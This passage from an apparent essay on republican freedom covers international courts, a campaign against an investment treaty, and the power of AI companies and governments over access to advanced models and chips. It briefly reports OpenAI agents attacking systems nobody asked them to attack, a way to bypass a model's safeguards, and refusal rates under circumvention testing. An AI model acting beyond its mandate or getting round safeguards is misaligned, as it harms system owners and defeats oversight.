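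The court needs some filter, because a prosecutor who had to pursue every accusation would achieve very little. A modest reform would let victims, if there were enough of them, ask the judges to review a refusal to investigate, as a referring state can. The judges could still say no, but they would have to consider the request. Bohman says only that people are beginning to make claims through such courts, and this reform would bring the court closer to what he has in mind.

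### The American sanctions

In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials, citing those warrants and the Afghan investigation. His government argues that the court has no authority over citizens of countries that have not joined. The judges answer that Palestine has joined, and that a member can give the court jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, whoever commits them.

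Republicans should not dismiss the American complaint, because Americans have no say in choosing a prosecutor who might charge them. But an American facing a French court has no say in choosing the prosecutor either, and people in Gaza and Afghanistan have no say over the foreign forces that operate there.

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned Khan, his two deputies and eight of the court's eighteen judges. It added the last two judges three days after they voted to reject an Israeli appeal. The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States, bar them from the country, and forbid Americans to provide them with money, goods or services. They also have effects outside the United States, because many foreign firms need American banks or customers and avoid the risk. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts,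 that he could no longer use ordinary payment cards, and that a booking site had cancelled his reservation at a hotel in France.

In Pettit's terms, the United States has replaced the option of voting against it with the option of doing so and losing one's bank card. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Washington also wanted the court to change its statute so that it could not prosecute Trump or his senior officials, and might sanction the whole court if it did not. Sanctions on the whole court would be a much greater threat, since it has to pay salaries, rent computers and protect witnesses. The sanctions order has no fixed end date and can be used for as long as the president renews the national emergency on which it rests.

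Seventy-nine states promptly issued a joint statement supporting the court, but more than forty members did not sign. Hungary welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025 instead of arresting him, and in June it gave notice that it would leave the court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September that they would leave too.

The court's supporters asked the EU to use its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions, but by the end of 2025 the Commission had not done so. Even if it had, banks would have had to choose between a European penalty and an American one. When the EU extended the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway.

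### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many people took this to mean that an American company had shut down the court's email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had not stopped serving the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

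These statements are compatible. Khan apparently lost his account, while the court and its other staff kept theirs. It is unclear whether Microsoft made the decision alone or the court agreed to remove him to protect everyone else's service. The answer matters for assigning blame, but less for deciding whether there was domination. Either way, the American government could put Microsoft at legal risk for serving a particular person, and the court had no quick way to replace Microsoft.

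In response, the International Criminal Court confirmed in October 2025 that it would move to openDesk, a German package of open-source office software. This reduces one dependence but leaves others, such as the court's need for banks. Countries that rely on a few foreign suppliers of advanced AI have a similar problem.

### What the courts could and could not do

The five questions from the beginning are easiest to compare when applied to the Nicaraguans endangered by the mines and raids, and to the people who alleged torture by Americans in Afghanistan.

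| Question | Nicaraguans | Alleged torture victims in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Who could interfere, and at what cost? | The United States, at some political cost but little military risk | American personnel, with little risk of trial abroad |
| Could their own state stop it? | Not alone | Hardly, since it relied on American troops and money |
| Was that state answerable to them? | Partly; the two sides disputed how far | Only weakly, and hardly at all after the Taliban took power in 2021 |
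| Could they bring the matter themselves? | No, and their government later dropped it | No, because the prosecutor decided |
| What checked the court? | Its need for states' consent, and UN members' power to elect its judges | Appeals, national courts' right to act first, and member states' power to elect or remove officials |

In both cases, the powerful state had more ways to escape the court's authority than the affected people had to gain access to it. A lack of checks on the courts' own power did not cause either failure.

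American defiance does not prove that such courts are unnecessary. The domination Nicaragua complained of was just as real after the veto, and *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* argues that the judgment kept its legal force and its value as an authoritative condemnation. But condemnation alone does not end domination, so showing that the courts are worth having also requires evidence that they can do more when governments help them.

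In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to the International Criminal Court on charges over killings in his campaign against drugs. The Philippines had left the court in 2019, but the judges claimed jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. Relatives of the dead had pressed for such a case for years. The arrest came only after Duterte's family fell out with the family of his successor, Ferdinand Marcos, so the court needed an ally with his own reasons to act. To act against a great power, the court would need many more allies, with banks and technology firms that could keep serving it under American pressure.

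If the injured Nicaraguans had had their own right to sue, Chamorro's government could not have given up their claims, and they could have asked the court to fix a sum. That right would not have guaranteed payment. Individuals could sue Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but after Russia invaded Ukraine and was expelled from the Council of Europe in 2022, it passed a law refusing to carry out judgments that became final after 15 March that year. A personal claim can protect people from a government that abandons their case, but if a foreign state loses and refuses to pay, they still need other states willing to penalize it.

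## Campaigns across borders: the 1998 investment treaty and the 2026 letter on pacing AI

Anyone can join a public campaign, unlike a court case, where the court can hear only the people its statute admits. Bohman thinks that publics that form across borders can influence governments before they have any formal power. One of his examples is the movement against the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty that rich countries tried to negotiate in the 1990s. He says the movement took the treaty off the agenda mostly by publicizing its contents. The treaty's opponents wanted governments to stop what they were doing. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies started a campaign for a government to do something new, which is closer to the power that Bohman values most.

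### What the treaty would have given investors

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 25 mostly rich members, began negotiating the treaty in 1995. The draft contained four important rules:

- A government had to treat foreign investors at least as well as its own.
- It could not impose certain conditions on them, such as buying from local suppliers.
- It had to compensate them for expropriation, including measures with an equivalent effect.
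- An investor who thought a government had broken the rules could take it to international arbitration without anyone's permission.

A country could withdraw after five years, but investments already made there would keep their protection for another fifteen.

A republican can defend such rules because a company that has built a power station abroad cannot take it home, which leaves it exposed to a host government that may seize it or refuse to pay for the electricity. But the draft gave investors a direct claim across borders without giving a matching claim to people they harmed.

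The phrase "equivalent effect" was also vague enough to worry governments. In April 1997 Ethyl Corporation, an American chemical company, used similar rules in the North American Free Trade Agreement to claim 251 million dollars from Canada, which had banned imports of its fuel additive. After a domestic trade panel also ruled against the ban, Canada lifted it in 1998 and paid the company about 13 million dollars. In Pettit's terms, the prospect of such a claim replaces the option of passing a law with the option of passing it and perhaps paying a large sum. A state that signs a treaty accepts this risk, but a parliament elected later might have had to wait fifteen years to be fully free of it.

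### From a leaked draft to the French withdrawal

Early in 1997 campaigners in North America obtained a confidential draft of the treaty and put it on the Internet. Groups such as the Council of Canadians, Public Citizen in the United States and the Third World Network in Malaysia explained it to their members and shared their analyses by email. At a meeting with the OECD in Paris that October, campaigners asked governments to suspend the talks and assess the treaty's social and environmental effects, but the governments continued negotiating. About 600 organisations in some 70 countries backed a joint statement against the draft.

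Opposition then spread to people with more influence over governments. French film-makers protested in February 1998 that the treaty would threaten support for French cinema. In March the European Parliament voted by 437 to 8 to urge member states not to accept the draft as it stood. In April OECD ministers announced a six-month pause so that governments could consult one another and their own societies.

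The French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, asked Catherine Lalumière, a member of the European Parliament, to examine the treaty. Her report criticised the draft and described a new kind of international civil society, whose members were well informed and in touch across borders. On 14 October Jospin told the National Assembly that France would leave the talks. In December the OECD announced that they had ended.

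### Did publicity stop it?

Many people see the treaty's defeat as the first sign that a global civil society could resist states and corporations, according to an article on openDemocracy, a political website. The rival explanation is that the treaty failed because governments could not agree. The OECD's draft of April 1998 was full of bracketed passages and footnotes recording their disputes. The United States had passed laws penalising foreign companies that did business in Cuba, Iran and Libya, and the Europeans wanted the treaty to restrain such laws. France and Canada wanted an exception for culture. The EU wanted to let its members favour one another. Governments also disagreed about labour and environmental standards. In February 1998 American officials said they would not be ready to sign that April.

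Businesses might have pressed governments to settle these disputes, but they were losing interest as the exceptions multiplied and governments kept most taxation out of the treaty. Andrew Walter emphasises this loss of interest in *NGOs, Business, and International Investment* (2001). In *Fighting the Wrong Enemy* (2000), the economist Edward Graham argues that the talks were already failing and that the campaigners at most finished them off.

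The dates support part of this account. Ministers had planned to finish by May 1997 but gave themselves another year when the campaign was only a few months old, so publicity cannot have caused that first delay. But governments often return to deadlocked negotiations, as they did after world trade talks collapsed in Brussels in 1990 and succeeded three years later. Saving the investment treaty required a government willing to make unpopular concessions, and by 1998 the campaign had made such concessions much less attractive. Some of the governments' disagreements also came from public pressure, as the French film-makers' protest shows. Bohman is therefore right that publicity mattered, but he gives it too much credit.

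Publicity also worked largely through the channels that Bellamy recommends. Jospin governed with Communists and Greens who opposed the treaty, so he had reason to listen to its critics. People in poor countries had no such influence over the negotiators, although the OECD hoped their governments would sign the treaty later. They benefited because their objections happened to match those of people who could put pressure on Jospin.

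The campaigners gained a hearing in Paris in October 1997 and influenced what negotiators discussed, but they had no right to put anything on the agenda, so they had only a weak form of communicative power. They never had decisional status, which limited what they could achieve afterwards. The campaign stopped one treaty but gained no power to propose better rules. Pairs of governments went on signing investment treaties, and the total rose from about 1,700 at the end of 1998 to more than 2,900 by 2015. Many of these treaties let investors sue governments much as the abandoned treaty would have.

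A later campaign, against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, did better because protesters could ask their own representatives to vote no. openDemocracy compares the investment treaty with this agreement on intellectual property, which governments had negotiated since 2008. After protests, several EU governments that had already signed the agreement said they would not ratify it, and the European Parliament rejected it in July 2012. The protesters still could not write a replacement.

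### A letter from inside the AI companies

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, though some news reports described the statement as a call for a slowdown.

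An early version of the statement had 1,171 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included the chief scientists of Meta AI and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The signatories had different aims. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

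John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, said the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Two firms might each prefer slowing down together to racing, but prefer racing to slowing down alone. Each may then keep racing because it does not know that the other is willing to slow down. A public statement by senior people at both firms can help by giving each firm evidence that the other is willing.

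It makes much less difference if each firm's first choice is to race ahead while the other slows down. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called this second situation by its standard name. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm can sincerely say that everyone should slow down and still have a reason to cheat. The firms would need a way to check on one another and a penalty for breaking the agreement, as the copper producers in the earlier example did. The tools the signatories requested would presumably include both.

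Some of their employers soon gave their support. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed pacing with the White House. The statement was therefore partly a message from powerful companies to their government, and could reach officials in a way few public campaigns can.

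### Amodei's plan and Trump's refusal

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the statement and argued that companies should slow down the improvement of their models. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in July, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

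1. Each leading AI company should give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

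Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman wrote the same day that independent evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same", as Financial Express reported in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

Amodei wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But his three steps give the work to evaluators, companies and governments. Nobody has to act on what the public concludes during the extra time, so Bohman would call this consultation at best.

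President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he called the executives' warnings "a hoax" and said the United States had to beat China. His former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. This is true of a single company, but it does not address the signatories' point that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to another.

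On 29 September Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). That day he and several companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews. The United States had also just agreed with China to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump was reluctant to do more, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" since America was ahead (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The letter's signatories had made their request to the government with the most legal power over their employers. Trump heard them and refused to slow development, and they had no way to make him or Congress reconsider.

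### What became of the evaluator pledges

The companies could carry out the first of Amodei's steps without the president. In October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval before publishing.

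Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Publicity may have helped, although the timing does not prove it.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), reported that OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo Research, one of the four, could interview, and could withhold information from it to protect security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but other observers reached similar conclusions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised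 the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors represent a public authority that can demand documents and punish a bank for refusing. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, and OpenAI could decide for itself how much of Altman's promise to keep. Both companies have some reason to treat their evaluators well, because they lose esteem if they don't, but the public can't choose the evaluators or send them back to ask another question.

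Outside researchers can still tell the public things it would not otherwise know. In November, METR reported from a separate review, begun before the evaluator pledge, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but admitted that the company's many redactions made them harder to check. The review overlapped with Amodei's September essay, so it is not a fair test of whether his appeal had any effect. But it shows how little the public could have learnt about the pace of development without the company's cooperation.

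### Where the campaign stood in December

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. A legal duty to admit evaluators would be an improvement because a company could no longer set or withdraw their access as it pleased.

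Amodei said in a post, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. OpenAI had published data on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and proposed using this as a measure of pace. Mowshowitz, who reported the proposal in *AI #196*, also noted that OpenAI had released new models that month. The companies had begun work on some of the tools the signatories wanted, but without the international effort they had asked the US government to support.

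The signatories thus gained a hearing almost immediately. Within four months, they had also put pacing on the agenda of their own companies and helped make it a national political issue. But signing the statement gave none of them decisional status. Amodei could delay Anthropic's training because he was already its chief executive, and he can also end the delay. People who would be safer if Anthropic waited longer have to rely on his judgment, which may be very good but which they do not control.

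### Whom do the signatories speak for?

The signatories know more than almost anyone else about how fast AI is advancing, so governments have good reason to listen to them. But this knowledge does not authorise them to represent the people AI will affect. A translator who may lose her work and a hospital exposed to cyberattacks have different interests from a researcher who owns shares in an AI company. They may want a longer pause than the researcher, or none at all. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a reason to let other people help write the rules, although it does not prove that the signatories are insincere.

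In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a more modest claim. They wrote that people like them were "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public", as The Hill reported, and they wanted companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism. They were offering the public information it needed to judge the companies for itself, which insiders can do without claiming to represent anyone.

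A petition open to everyone can include more of the people affected. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is safe and has public support. The call had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. But people choose whether to sign a petition, so even a long list of names may not reflect what the public thinks. The 600 organisations that opposed the investment treaty may not have reflected public opinion either, although they were spread over many countries.

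### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies try to solve this problem by choosing members at random, usually with adjustments for age, sex and region, and giving them time to hear evidence and deliberate. In March 2024 Taiwan's government invited people by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 volunteers, selected to reflect the population, deliberated online in small groups. They supported requiring platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and in July the legislature passed a law with similar requirements. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly was probably not the law's only cause. No assembly held in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had as clear an effect on a decision about AI.

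Taiwan's assembly discussed a question that the government had chosen, and the legislature could have ignored the assembly's answer. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia gave an assembly more power. It asked 160 randomly selected citizens to consider how the province should elect its legislature, and the government promised in advance to hold a referendum on any new system they proposed. Almost 58 per cent of voters supported the proposal in 2005, but it needed 60 per cent to pass. The assembly could force a public vote without making the decision itself, which is very close to the power that Bohman wants citizens to have.

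An assembly on the pace of AI could work the same way if someone promised to put its proposals to a vote. The US Congress could promise this for a law governing American companies, and it could even invite assembly members from other countries. Those members would help start the deliberation, but only American representatives would vote on the result.

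## Access to advanced AI and chips by permission of a few

A citizens' assembly might influence how fast companies develop AI. In the meantime, a few companies and governments decide who may use the most capable systems and who may buy the chips needed to build others. They often have good reasons for refusing someone, but a good reason does not give the person refused any control over the decision.

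### Who has the models and the chips

Frontier developers, the companies that train today's most capable AI systems, are few and mostly American. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Few others can afford the chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

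The United States also has most of the computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) attributed about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset to the United States and 15 per cent to China as of March 2025. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and companies have built a great deal since. Most developers want chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. A few suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, make the machines that produce these chips.

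Even the largest developers depend on one another. Anthropic reportedly pays its competitor SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month to use its data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. A French hospital that uses Anthropic's Claude may therefore need Anthropic to keep its account open, SpaceX to keep renting computers to Anthropic, and the American government to let foreigners use Claude.

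### When a refusal to sell is domination

A seller who refuses a customer usually does not dominate them. If one printer turns down an order for leaflets, the customer can go to another. In Pettit's terms, a company that offers a new AI model adds an option to those the buyer already has, and the buyer can refuse it. But if the buyer cannot manage without the model and has nowhere else to get one, whatever the buyer does with it depends on the supplier's permission.

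Suppose a newspaper relies on one company's model to search leaked documents, and no other model is good enough. The company has never refused the newspaper anything. But if the company can close the account whenever it likes, the editor has a reason not to investigate the company. The newspaper may be less free than one that hired more researchers instead of opening an account.

Law can remove much of this power without forcing anyone to serve every customer. In many countries, an electricity company may cut off a household for not paying its bills but not for which political party it supports, and the household can complain to a regulator. Whether a supplier dominates someone by refusing them therefore depends mainly on how badly they need the product, whether an independent supplier would provide it, and who controls the grounds for refusing.

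### Astra's cyber capabilities

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI explained why only a small group would have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

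When experts tested Astra, it built an attack that began as soon as a browser opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox, a barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This makes a strong safety case for limiting access. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while software companies need time to repair flaws and get users to install updates. Giving defenders access first gives them some of that time. OpenAI cannot rely on closing an attacker's account, because the attacker may already have done the damage. It also cannot rely on the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.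 OpenAI's monitoring may stop many of the rest, but an attacker can try more than once.

OpenAI chooses the first testers. It planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme, but gave no date or criteria for admission and mentioned no way to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that for an earlier model, in April 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply through an OpenAI representative, and the most permissive tier was by invitation. OpenAI expected to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so access in stages can still reach many people.

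A hospital that OpenAI refuses access to Astra can still defend its computers as it did before, so at first OpenAI has only declined to give it something new. But if criminals obtain a model as capable as Astra, the hospital's older defences may no longer be enough, and it will need the permission of OpenAI or a similar company to protect its patients' records. The refusal then becomes more serious, even though OpenAI has done nothing further.

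OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI might be too generous to a large customer, or too strict with a security company that competes with it. Its safety concerns may be sincere, but this commercial interest is a reason for someone else to hear complaints. An appeal would add little danger, because OpenAI could keep denying the applicant access while an independent reviewer considered the case. The reviewer would need funding, technical staff and the authority to overrule OpenAI.

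### The threat to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a popular program for writing code with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, a rival to OpenAI, bought it in August 2026 for 60 billion dollars. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

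OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It complained that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the most the contract allowed. It mentioned no appeal, though SpaceX could presumably have gone to court if it thought OpenAI had broken the contract.

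OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the program Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the agreement includes Astra and stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output. The companies did not publish the financial terms, and OpenAI did not explain its reversal. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Neither company has confirmed this.

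SpaceX would have a weak claim that OpenAI dominated it. SpaceX trains its own models, owns some of the largest data centres in the world, and bought Cursor when OpenAI's contract with Cursor already allowed OpenAI to leave after a change of owner. Cursor's users had less influence, but most had other options. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that they could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. They could also have switched to another company's model. For most of them, the planned cutoff looks like an ordinary, if inconvenient, refusal to sell.

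A small company that had built its whole product on one model would be much more exposed. It could not offer OpenAI a data centre, and 76 days might be too short to rebuild the product. If OpenAI could also cancel for any reason, the company might avoid criticising OpenAI or supporting a law that OpenAI opposed. OpenAI's regret about the effect on developers did not stop it from giving notice, so a longer notice period and a fixed list of reasons for cancellation would protect such a company better than regret.

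### Licences for chips

The United States government can also refuse to permit a sale that both the seller and the buyer want. The Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, as Reuters explained in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Within a year, the department used this authority both to allow exports and to block them.

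In January 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half the amount sent to customers for use in the United States.

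On 16 November the bureau announced much tighter rules to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power that they could not buy. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the two main requirements:

- A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.
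- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The limit of 750 chips is less than one per cent of the number that OpenAI used to train Astra. American officials fear that foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies will use advanced computing against the United States. This is a serious reason for controls, and Pettit's sovereign liberties do not include helping one country to attack another.

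The rule would take effect on publication, and the public would then have 60 days to comment. Data centres already serving the companies in question would have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the department used a 2018 export law to act without prior notice and comment. An applicant can ask the under secretary who runs the bureau to reconsider a refusal, but the same law exempts export decisions from the general statute under which American courts review federal agencies. Foreign governments have no formal part in the decision.

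A Malaysian company thus needs permission to buy chips that an American company can install next door without permission. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reported that officials will decide case by case whether a sale is contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. They will also consider how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the bureau. "Foreign policy interests" can cover almost anything a president cares about. Brazil has reason to worry because Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many of its goods in 2025, citing the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. A country that has to consider its chip supply whenever it disagrees with Washington fails Pettit's straight-talk test.

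Singapore and Malaysia responded cautiously. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there used their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister told operators to comply, though he was unsure how the rule would affect some of them. This cooperation does not prove that either country was intimidated. Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating several companies over chip purchases in February 2025, so its government had its own reasons to prevent smuggling. China could be blunter, and its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", as reported in The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

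Pettit would probably want the five countries to bargain together. But each has a reason to seek its own exception, and on 17 November, one day after the announcement, Singapore and the United States agreed to discuss arrangements for Singapore's users. A separate deal may be the best Singapore can get, but it would leave the other four in a weaker position.

Congress may soon take back some control. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three measures on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of exports. Bellamy would welcome a legislature that checks its government's foreign policy, but Congress answers only to American voters, and many of the act's supporters want stricter controls. Another, the Match Act, would press American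 allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese companies would then need to consider a second government's views on goods they make at home.

### Switching off Fable

On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict two finished AI models, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

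The government gave no details of its security concern in its letter. According to RANE (2026), a company that analyses political and security risks, the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass Mythos 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem too narrow to justify withdrawing a commercial model. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

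The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (reported in Fortune, 2026). A foreign ministry that uses Fable might reasonably want to know what that work involved.

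Republicans generally want governments to be able to restrain powerful companies. The danger may also have been real, and a government should not publish instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. But it could have explained its reasons in confidence to a court or a congressional committee with power to end the order. Without that check, customers in every country lost a product they were paying for and could not find out whether the reason was good, though the American customers could at least vote against the government later.

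### Can open-weight models protect users?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. These open-weight models offer a possible way to avoid depending on companies such as OpenAI. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026 (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026).

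Such a short lag greatly reduces the power of a company that sells closed models. If it cuts off a translator, she can run her own model that is about as good as the best one of four months ago, which she probably found adequate then. The company cannot demand much from her, because it can withhold only the difference between that model and its own. Running her own model may take more money and effort, but it gives her an alternative that does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

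The lag matters more to a hospital under attack, because criminals with a newer model may find flaws that the hospital's older model misses. The lag for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, may also be longer or shorter than the general lag of four months.

Open models also affect the safety case for limiting access to Astra. If the four-month lag holds for cyber skills, then by about January 2027 anyone, including hospitals and attackers, will be able to run a model as capable as Astra outside OpenAI's control and monitoring. OpenAI's restrictions will have given defenders four useful months to prepare. If open models take much longer to catch up, the restrictions will protect people for longer, but defenders will also depend on OpenAI for longer.

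A user who can download a model still needs chips to run it. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company may need an American licence for the chips even if the model is free. A developer needs far more chips to train the next model. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection, a startup developing open models, would pay SpaceX 150 million dollars a month for computing capacity through 2029. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could probably find another customer, but Reflection might struggle to find as many chips in that time. Because SpaceX sells closed models, Reflection would depend on a competitor for its computing capacity.

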